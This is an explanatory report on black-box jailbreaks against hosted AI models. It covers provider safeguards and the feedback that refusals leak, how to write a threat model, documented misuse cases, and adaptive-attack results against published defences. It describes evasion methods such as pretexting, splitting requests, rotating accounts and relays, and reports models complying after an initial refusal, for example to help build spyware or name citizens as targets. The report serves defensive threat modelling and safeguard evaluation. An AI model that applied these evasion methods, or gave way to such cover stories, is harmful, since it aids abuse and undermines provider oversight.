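# Black-box jailbreaks by attackers who can probe a hosted AI model: threat model, testing and misuse risk

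## How hosted models are guarded, and what an outsider can see

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers. Customers send it text or files through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers back, but they never hold a copy of the model. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models work this way. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network, and add further checks around the models because the training sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent.

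An outsider who attempts a jailbreak on a hosted model starts with black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs like any other customer. This access is limited, but the outsider can use it repeatedly and observe each result. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" for everything in between.

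### One request, from account check to later review

A provider may know something about a customer before it reads their prompt. Some users have to submit a copy of a government-issued ID, which OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* attributes to compliance and security. Verification can also loosen restrictions. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a pilot scheme that lets people who verify their identity use the models for higher-risk security work. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement from just before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different treatment, and a tester with a single account will not notice.

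Many requests come through another company's product built on the API, so the provider sees that company's account and not the person typing. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that such companies attach a stable identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking everyone else. A blocked user gets an error on every later request.

A safety classifier then checks the virus question. This is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. They check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the customer never typed can trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a blocked biology question in the app usually produces a notice and then an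 answer from Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, labelled with that model's name. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked API request returns a normal, successful response with the stop reason "refusal". The response also includes a label for the policy area that triggered the classifier, if one applies: cyber, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of reasoning, or general harms. The request goes to a weaker model only if the developer has set that up.

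Anthropic did not show all of this at first. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a paragraph in the 319-page system card (the document in which a developer discloses its safety testing) revealed that the model would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic now lists that category among the visible switches. A silent downgrade deprives both attackers and honest customers of a signal, and it leaves testers unable to tell a blocked answer from a merely poor one.

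If the classifier lets the virus question through, the model may still decline because of its safety training. In a chat, this usually looks like an ordinary reply, either a sentence or two of refusal or an answer that leaves out the risky part. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks. Both can reach a developer under the stop reason "refusal", but the label shows which classifier, if any, was responsible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same prompt.

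Another set of checks runs while the model writes its answer. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors Astra's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check is complete. All conversations also pass through a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic is biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model trained for the purpose matches the response to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

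Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement after first judging inputs and outputs separately. An answer that looks harmless on its own can be alarming when read with the question that prompted it. Anthropic's account of the second generation of its "Constitutional Classifiers" describes a probe that needs little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The probe can flag generously because a flagged exchange gets a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

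To an outsider, a check on the output looks like a delay. In an earlier version of an OpenAI help page, the notice says that the request "requires additional safety checks", and the user can retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. Then either the answer continues or the user learns that the content "can't be shown". OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Sometimes the text stops partway, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any text already received.

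Real services are more complicated than this sequence of checks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides the defences into six stages: training the model, guarding the input, guarding the output, rewriting the prompt before the model reads it, intervening while the model generates text, and revising the answer afterwards. An outsider usually cannot tell which of these a given service uses.

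Even an answer that gets through may have consequences later. Accounts that cross OpenAI's risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human. In the system card for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI lists what can follow:

- extra monitoring, or a move to a stricter blocking configuration
- a prompt to apply for a trusted-access programme
- loss of access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities
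- suspension or a ban

OpenAI says it sends organisations on the API an error and a warning email after repeated high-risk requests, then removes their access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity can lead to a temporary loss of access, which is signalled by an error code specific to the cyber policy and can be appealed. A company that has not attached user identifiers may lose access for everyone because of one customer.

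None of these responses is good evidence that a request was dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". This margin was wide when Fable 5 launched. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, then got a normal answer days later. Likewise, a prompt that gets past the classifier may fall within the margin and obtain only help that the provider would not consider harmful.

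### Universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

A narrow jailbreak unblocks a specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can find it once and keep using it. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, but they don't all define them the same way. Anthropic describes a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". OpenAI requires the technique to succeed across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. It asked its outside testers for violating output on "multiple examples" as a first filter, before longer tests of whether the technique held up over extended tasks. A company's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests, and which ones, a technique had to unblock to count as universal.

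In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in the form of prompt injection that matters most for security, an attacker puts instructions in something the model reads for an innocent user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's emails. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel and have no reliable way to separate them.

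The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are used inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Luo and Han note that OWASP, a software security organisation, classes jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override instructions from the company or from the developer of an app. Jailbreaks by a user and attacks through text planted by someone else need different defences. A jailbreaker holds the account, reads every reply and can have the account suspended. Someone who plants text on a web page may never see what the model did with it, and suspending the user's account would punish the victim.

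### What a failed attempt gives away

Spam filters offer a familiar comparison. Imagine someone who wants to get an advertisement past a large email provider's filter. They cannot inspect the filter, but they can open a mailbox with the same provider, send themselves the advertisement and look at where it lands. If it goes to junk, they change something and send it again. The filter has worked correctly every time, and its correct decisions are what they learn from. (Attackers have also sent Gmail millions of emails to corrupt the filter's training, a case that NIST describes. That is poisoning, which changes the filter. Probing leaves it as it was.)

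The junk folder gives the attacker only one bit of feedback, which is whether the filter blocked the message. Twenty such yes-or-no answers can in principle single out one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. With a real model they narrow the search much less, because prompts can't be ordered so that each answer rules out half of those remaining. But a hosted model often returns more than one bit. It may give a reason for declining, label the policy area or answer part of the question, and each of these helps the attacker decide what to change.

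An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts in response to the particular defence it faces. OpenAI tests its models against a fixed set of known prompts and against adaptive attackers, which read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns. The fixed prompts don't change in response to the model's answers, so results from them give little evidence of how the defence would hold up against a customer who keeps trying.

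Providers usually include some information in a refusal, because a developer whose legitimate product keeps triggering a classifier needs to know which one. It is hard to say how much this information helps an attacker, but OpenAI plainly thinks it helps. Its own red-teamers, whom it pays to attack its systems, can see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and outside testers get feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. OpenAI reports that this access makes weaknesses easier to find than external responses alone. Ordinary customers see none of it, and the public account of the safeguards omits details that might help attackers.

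An attacker also loses little when a prompt is blocked, only a few seconds and perhaps the price of processing it. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any answer begins, and says it does this to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale. The charge covers biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, where false alarms are rarest. Cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point are free. Since the charge is only the normal rate for the text sent, it probably matters more to someone sending hundreds of thousands of requests than to someone trying fifty variations by hand. Losing the account is a bigger threat, provided that the attacker can't simply open another. OpenAI asks companies that build on its API to stop users who lose their accounts from opening new ones.

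An attacker's need for repeated queries also helps the defender. In biology, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, so it worries less about any single response that slips past one layer of safeguards. If so, the attacker has to succeed many times while the provider can review the account's history. This argument is weaker when one answer is enough to cause the harm, or when the attacker spreads the work over many accounts.

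### Why "harmful" is hard to pin down

Research on attacks against machine learning is older than chatbots, and its early problems were much more clearly defined. In a typical one, the attacker could change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if a classifier then gave the wrong label, which anyone could check. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that with language models, the attacker can type anything, and whether the reply is harmful is a matter of judgement. Non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work, for example. Some apparent successes reveal nothing, as when a model repeats harmful text that the user has just supplied.

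Rando and colleagues also report a contrary view, that stopping a jailbreak might be conceptually simpler than classifying images, because the defender only has to prevent one kind of behaviour, whatever the context, and need not get every label right. That seems fair for behaviour with clear boundaries, but much of what providers block doesn't have them. The same explanation of how a virus enters human cells belongs in any virology course and could also be one small step in a weapons project. Whoever scores an attack therefore has to decide beforehand how specific and useful an answer must be to count as a success.

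## Writing down the attacker's access, knowledge and budget

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a defence has to withstand, and one of its entries is the standard an answer must meet to count as a success. Without that description, "we tried to jailbreak it and failed" could mean that a student spent an afternoon on it or that a company spent six months.

A very short description of the attacker is sometimes enough for a research paper. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six jailbreak defences on models running on local machines. Their attacker can only send queries, in one message or over several, does not know which defence is in place, and uses prompts already in public circulation. They chose this weak attacker because a defence that fails against public prompts has failed regardless of what a specialist could do. One of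 the six, a monitor that rereads the conversation after every turn, raised no alert during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. If it had caught every jailbreak, that would have been poor evidence that it would catch an attacker who had studied it.

Pratap and colleagues also note that local models run without the moderation and abuse detection that API-served models have, so their attacker has no account to lose. A threat model for a hosted service needs to cover the attacker's accounts and several other things that a laboratory test can ignore.

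### Goals and resources

The attacker's goal comes first because most of the other entries depend on it. Someone who wants one answer can stop at the first success. Someone looking for a universal jailbreak can tolerate many failures, because one working technique can be reused for many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that was copying Claude's abilities without permission and wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic's safeguards protect. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, and the lab then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. The share of requests blocked during the trial run would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well the safeguard worked.

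The query budget is the number of requests the attacker may send to the target. The threat model should state whether this limit applies per harmful question, per account or in total, because 1,000 requests is a very different limit in each case. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports one cluster of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Google's Gemini models. The senders wanted to copy the model's reasoning, so the figure indicates what volume is feasible, not how many requests a typical jailbreaker sends.

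An attacker with a surrogate model can do much of the work without the provider seeing it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known automated attack uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to produce a single short string. Sending that many queries to a hosted model would be slow, expensive and conspicuous. If the attacker runs them against a surrogate on their own computer, the provider receives only the finished attempts. The threat model should therefore include the surrogate, because leaving it out can make a large effort look small. It should also describe how closely the surrogate resembles the hosted model, since attempts developed on one may not work on the other.

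Money, time and accounts can partly replace one another. Providers limit how fast each account may send requests, so an attacker with more accounts can send them faster. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic says this was to evade platform limits and detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from labs copying Claude with those from unrelated customers.

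A budget of $500 means little unless the threat model also specifies whether the attacker is willing to steal. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think-tanks with the help of Claude, and paid nothing for it because the requests ran on API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Rotating the keys let the hacktivist blend in with those customers' traffic.

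An attacker may be skilled at getting past safeguards without knowing the subject, or the reverse. A novice in biology who gets an answer out of a guarded model may not be able to tell whether it is right, and so can mistake a confidently worded but useless answer for a success. A working biologist can check each reply and adjust their approach, and so gets better feedback from the same text.

### What comes back from the model

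Nasr and colleagues, a group drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and companies, attacked 12 published defences and sorted attackers by what they can see. They used three levels of access:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift any number inside the model.
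- Black-box with logits: the attacker can send any input and gets back scores for the possible next words, from which they can work out how likely each word was.
- Black-box, generation only: the attacker gets the final text, or a classifier's final label, with no measure of confidence.

Generation-only access to a two-label classifier gives the attacker one bit of feedback per query. This should be a separate access level because it changes what the attacker can learn from a failure. An attacker who sees scores can tell that a refusal has become slightly less likely even though the model still refuses, and one who sees text can compare refusals and notice that one was partly helpful. With one bit, the attacker can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They should therefore need more attempts to make the same progress, but progress is still possible. Boundary Point Jailbreaking,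 an automated attack on safety classifiers, works using only whether each query was blocked.

Hosted services rarely fit a single access level. A request may first meet an input classifier that reveals one bit, then a model that returns several paragraphs. Anthropic's API has seven possible classifier outcomes: five policy labels, a block without a label, and no block. One request can therefore reveal at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, about the classifiers. Someone who asks only about biology will learn little more than one bit, because nearly every block will carry the biology label. Recording the access level separately for each component is clearer than calling the whole service "black-box".

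Published attacks may rely on information that a hosted service doesn't give its customers. In Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks on stand-alone detectors, the attacking program received each detector's confidence score along with its verdict. A customer of a hosted model normally gets no such score. The attacks show that weak points exist, but an outsider might need many more attempts to find them. This is weak reassurance, though, because human attackers in the same study succeeded in every case they tried, some of them with only limited information and feedback.

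### App access and API access

The provider of a chat app writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts, but API customers write their own. An attacker with API access can therefore set the instructions for every conversation, a route that a tester who used only the app would miss. Anthropic found a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people its users talked to. The studio used the system prompt to tell Claude never to admit that it was automated. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and nothing in any single conversation showed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

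API access also makes automation easy. The Bangladeshi operator's program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Software can also read the result of each request, and it can interpret the API's refusal code more easily than a notice in a chat window. App customers can automate some work too. A Chinese municipal police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate a daily system for monitoring public opinion. A threat model for app access may therefore be out of date if it assumes that the attacker types each request by hand.

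Identity checks also differ between the two routes. App users face the provider's own checks, which Iranian propaganda workers got around with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. People who reach the model through another company's product or a reseller may never face those checks. Some business customers also have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of their requests. This protects confidential work but removes most of what an investigator would read afterwards. The threat model should specify whether the attacker can reach the model under this arrangement.

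### How much the attacker knows

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, divide attackers by their knowledge of the defence. AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation into a prompt before the model reads it, following a rule that software learned by trial and error. The punctuation is meant to break up the patterns that many jailbreaks rely on while leaving ordinary questions readable. A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model and does not know there is a defence. A defence-aware attacker knows that some defence of this kind is active, but does not know the rule. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can tune attacks against the model and the defence together.

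Reš and colleagues tested only the defence-unaware attacker. They ran 22 types of fixed attack on 33 models and had another model score the answers from 0, for no help at all, to 10, for full compliance. The most common score fell from 10 without the defence to 2 with it, though some severe failures remained. They call the defence-aware attacker realistic but claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. This limit matters to anyone thinking of deploying the method, because a provider that announces the defence will face fewer attackers who are unaware of it.

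Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system is designed. This convention, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues follow it and also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence should not count as secure in the way a good cipher does if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

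The comparison with ciphers is a little awkward because most jailbreak defences have no key. A cipher's key is short and random, and its owner can replace it quickly if it leaks. The closest equivalents in a jailbreak defence, such as AlcaTRAz's rule or a classifier's weights, take effort to replace, and they act on every request, so anyone with an account can study their effects. Much of the rest is already public. OpenAI and Anthropic both outline the layers of their safeguards, so anyone who reads their documents is defence-aware. Former staff and outside testers know more.

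Nasr and colleagues directly measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the model takes the same action in both runs, planted text probably caused it, so MELON flags the action. The defence relies on attackers not knowing about the second run. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about that run, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the published method and its implementation.

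MELON stopped only 24% of the uninformed attacks, so it was a weak defence even when attackers didn't know about it. It stopped 5% of the informed ones, so about four-fifths of the protection it did give depended on the attacker's ignorance. These results cover one defence under one kind of attack, and others may depend on secrecy more or less.

A practical objection to Kerckhoffs's principle is that real attackers know very little and providers soon ban them. If so, testing against fully informed experts exaggerates the danger, and the money might be better spent on catching abusers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. But that total combines many kinds of violation and doesn't show how long each account had lasted or whether its owner opened another, so individual cases are a better test of the objection.

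### What people did after a refusal

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacking group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system it had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The group then posed as a contestant in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave it information that could help it exploit the system. Google says the group kept using this pretext for several weeks, for work that included phishing and developing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Google eventually disabled the group's assets and adjusted its classifiers and the model.

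TEMP.Zagros, a hacking group sponsored by the Iranian state, also ran into refusals while using Gemini for research on custom malware. It posed as a student working on a final project or as someone writing a paper. The group carelessly asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign.

Anthropic's cases include a user with links to a Chinese police academy. Claude refused to process and write up a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic banned this user and two related operations, and acknowledged that in one of the cases Claude had complied across many sessions without any safeguard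 blocking it.

Another operator, in Iran, used free accounts spread over 16 single-person organisations to write surveillance software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the operator got further by splitting the work into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. The result was a modular Windows spyware program that could log keystrokes, capture screenshots and steal saved passwords. As far as Anthropic could tell, the operator used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run live attacks.

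Providers do not always spot such people themselves. Anthropic's detection systems found a technology company in Istanbul that was selling an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia and that bargained over the wording whenever Claude refused. But a Russian operator running propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic came to light only through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside research project. The operator had asked Claude to name real people as militants, which might have led security forces to act against them. When Claude declined, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

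Sometimes a refusal does end the attempt, at least on that service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. The model refused and the user paused. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. The campaign doesn't seem to have achieved much. The most-viewed image OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but the user's employers had other tools, including Chinese models running on their own machines.

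All of these people got caught, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so the cases don't show how often persistence works. The objection to Kerckhoffs's principle seems right about attackers' ignorance, since nothing in these accounts suggests that the operators understood how the safeguards worked. But they got through with a cover story, a change of wording or a smaller request. That should worry providers more than reassure them, because some safeguards gave way to people with no special knowledge.

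The claim that providers soon ban attackers is less well supported. The hacking group that used the competition story had access for several weeks, and the hacktivist with stolen keys had access for a month. Losing one account can also matter little to an attacker who has 28 others.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are trying to find out different things. Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. For that purpose, the test should assume an attacker who knows everything. A provider estimating next year's misuse should assume a more realistic mix of people, most of them poorly informed. The difference between the two estimates is the protection that secrecy, limited skill and bans currently provide, and the part that comes from secrecy can vanish once somebody publishes the details.

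### A worked example: a hosted model with a biology classifier

Suppose a company offers a model through an app and an API. A biology classifier screens requests and answers, and users see a notice when it blocks one. Opening an account requires a phone number, and repeated blocks lead to a review and possibly a ban. The company wants to describe two attackers, a novice and a funded team. The quantities below are illustrative assumptions, which a real provider would replace with its own.

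| Entry | Novice acting alone | Funded team |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usable answers to a few blocked questions | A universal jailbreak that lasts through months of troubleshooting |
| What counts as success | Specific help beyond what textbooks and a search engine offer | Answers to most of a fixed set of questions that a specialist judges correct and useful |
| Route | App, typed by hand | App, API and resellers, largely automated, with its own system prompts |
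| Feedback from the classifier | One bit: blocked or not | One bit, plus the policy label from the API |
| Feedback from the model | Text that the novice cannot reliably check | Text that specialists can check |
| Knowledge of the defence | Unaware until the first block, then aware | Aware from the start; the company also runs a test in which the team knows every detail |
| Query budget, in total | 200 requests | 100,000 requests |
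| Money | $100 | $500,000, including salaries |
| Time | Two weeks | Six months |
| Skill | Little biology, and jailbreaks copied from the internet | Working biologists, and people experienced in attacking models |
| Accounts | One, and perhaps a second after a ban | Several hundred, with replacements ready |
| Surrogate models | None | Open-weight models on its own hardware |
| If the service blocks them | Tries another chatbot or gives up | Sends blocked requests to a more permissive model |

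Much of the right-hand column has precedents. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus better at spreading and at evading the immune system. Investigators at Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and used zero data retention to hide the content of its traffic. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm, and research of this kind can also help with vaccines. The method matters for a threat model because it would work equally well for someone with worse intentions.

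Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks, the platform's developer was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. A pre-release test of the software failed if a prompt that Claude would normally reject still reached Claude. The classifier worked as intended, but some of the work continued on other models. The table's final row therefore covers what attackers do when the service blocks them.

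A second case suggests that the threat model should also include which other models the same account can reach. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes the use of these models to the stronger safeguards on its more capable ones, and judges that the help was mostly clerical. The classifier succeeded if the weaker models are too weak to add meaningful risk. The company in the example should therefore list every model on its service and say which ones the classifier covers.

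The definition of success needs the same care. In about an hour, one customer of another reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this without a jailbreak because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, even though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. A team with real expertise may prefer to stay within the rules by describing its work in a respectable way, and a count of successful jailbreaks will not include that team.

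Anthropic says its biology classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information that would make known biological weapons accessible to them, so the novice column describes the attacker that the classifier most directly has to stop. Two hundred requests are enough for a novice to try a fair number of published jailbreaks, but probably not enough for the long troubleshooting that OpenAI expects a biological attacker to need, particularly if the attacker can't recognise a wrong answer.

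Some entries in the table depend on others, including across columns. For example, the novice's small budget is an obstacle only while the novice has to find a jailbreak. If the funded team, or a hobbyist with similar skills, finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the novice needs only one request to copy it and can use the other 199 to ask about biology. The company therefore can't dismiss a weakness just because few people have the expertise to find it. It also has to consider how easily others could reuse what those experts found, and how quickly it could respond once that happened.

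## Fixing the defence before the attacker starts

Even a complete threat model leaves open whether the defender may change the defence after seeing the attacks. Suppose the company with the biology classifier hires a test team and collects the 50 prompts that got through. The company adjusts the classifier until it blocks all 50, then announces that none of the team's attacks works any more. The announcement is true, but it gives no reason to expect the classifier to block a new prompt from a customer.

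Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this problem in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, when most research on such attacks concerned image classifiers. They asked other researchers to specify whether the attacker or the defender goes first and whether the game repeats. If the attacker goes first, the defender has a large advantage, because an attack method that ignores the defence keeps producing the same kind of input. The defender can collect samples and train a new model to handle them. An attacker who goes second can tailor inputs to the model in use, so the defender has no fixed pattern to learn. Several groups had published detectors for manipulated images that were reliable only if the attacker went first, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this cycle.

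### Why it helps to move second

Let L(d, a) be the share of harmful requests for which attack a succeeds against defence d. The attacker wants L to be high and the defender wants it to be low. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender looks at the attack and picks whichever defence makes L smallest. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker looks at the defence and picks whichever attack makes L largest. When both sides choose as well as they can, the two results obey this inequality:

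max over a of (min over d of L(d, a)) ≤ min over d of (max over a of L(d, a))

The left side is the attacker's success when the attacker commits first, and the right side is the attacker's success when the defender does. The inequality holds because, for any defence d′ and any attack a′, the smallest value of L against a′ is at most L(d′, a′), which is at most the largest value of L against d′. This is true for every pair, so it is also true for the attacker's best choice on the left and the defender's best choice on the right.

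The gap between the two sides can be as large as possible. Suppose there are two defences and two attacks, and each defence stops exactly one attack:

| Attacker's success | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0% | 100% |
| Defence B | 100% | 0% |

If the attacker commits to Attack 1 first, the defender picks Defence A and the attack never succeeds. But if the defender commits to Defence A first, the attacker picks Attack 2 and always succeeds. An honest tester could therefore report an attack success rate of 0% or 100% for the same set of defences, depending only on who chose first.

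Running both defences at once adds a third row with 0% in both columns, and the gap closes until somebody finds an attack that gets past the pair. The combination also blocks every harmless request that either defence would have blocked alone. In general, a gap can open whenever the best defence differs from one attack to another. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) makes this point about a related mathematical problem, in which choosing the best defence separately for each group of attacks can give too favourable an answer because one defence has to face all of them.

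Suppose the defender instead tosses a fair coin for each request to choose between A and B, and the attacker knows about the coin but can't see how it lands. Either attack now succeeds half the time. An attacker who has to go first can also toss a coin and succeed half the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both sides can randomise, the order of moves doesn't affect the expected result in any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Physical security relies on the same idea. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) gives the example of a defender who commits to a randomised patrol schedule, which an attacker may observe or learn before responding.

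Randomising helps a hosted model less than it helps a patrol, because the attacker can try again. If the provider tosses a fresh coin for every request, the same attack sent five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, about 97%. If the provider tosses the coin once per account, the attacker tries Attack 1, then Attack 2, and gets through by the second request. Randomising is more useful when the attacker loses something with a failed attempt, such as an account that is hard to replace. A provider can still fix a randomised defence before a test by recording the probabilities without revealing how each toss will land.

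### Twelve defences that had to go first

Nasr and colleagues made the defender commit first. Most of the 12 defences in their study had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and the attackers could adapt to each one. The defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting: Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a defensive instruction that its developers optimised against earlier attacks.
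- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel, like MELON, relies on a hidden check.

The attackers also came in four kinds. One used gradients and so needed white-box access. Another was a language model that learned from the scores its attempts received. A third was a search program in which a language model revised earlier attempts, and the fourth was human. All four proposed attacks, tested them and revised the promising ones.

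Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The learning attacker beat RPO on 98% of harmful requests and Circuit Breakers on 100%, and the gradient attack beat RPO on 96%. The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection. Attackers' success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from the 2% originally reported to 96%. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tried. Data Sentinel had originally been reported to miss almost no attacks, but the adaptive attacker got past it every time.

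The table below shows results for the remaining defences, except MetaSecAlign, on two of the models tested. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading text that may contain planted instructions. "Fixed" is the success rate of one standard attack supplied with the benchmark. "Adaptive" is the success rate of the search program, which could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column shows how much ordinary work the assistant still completed.

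| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
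| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

With no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 0% of scenarios, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. Anyone who had put a filter in front of the model and run only the fixed attack could have credited the filter with the 0% result.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74% without it. When the search program succeeded, it needed a median of 46 queries against PIGuard, compared with 13 against the unprotected model. An attacker could still easily send 46 queries in an afternoon.

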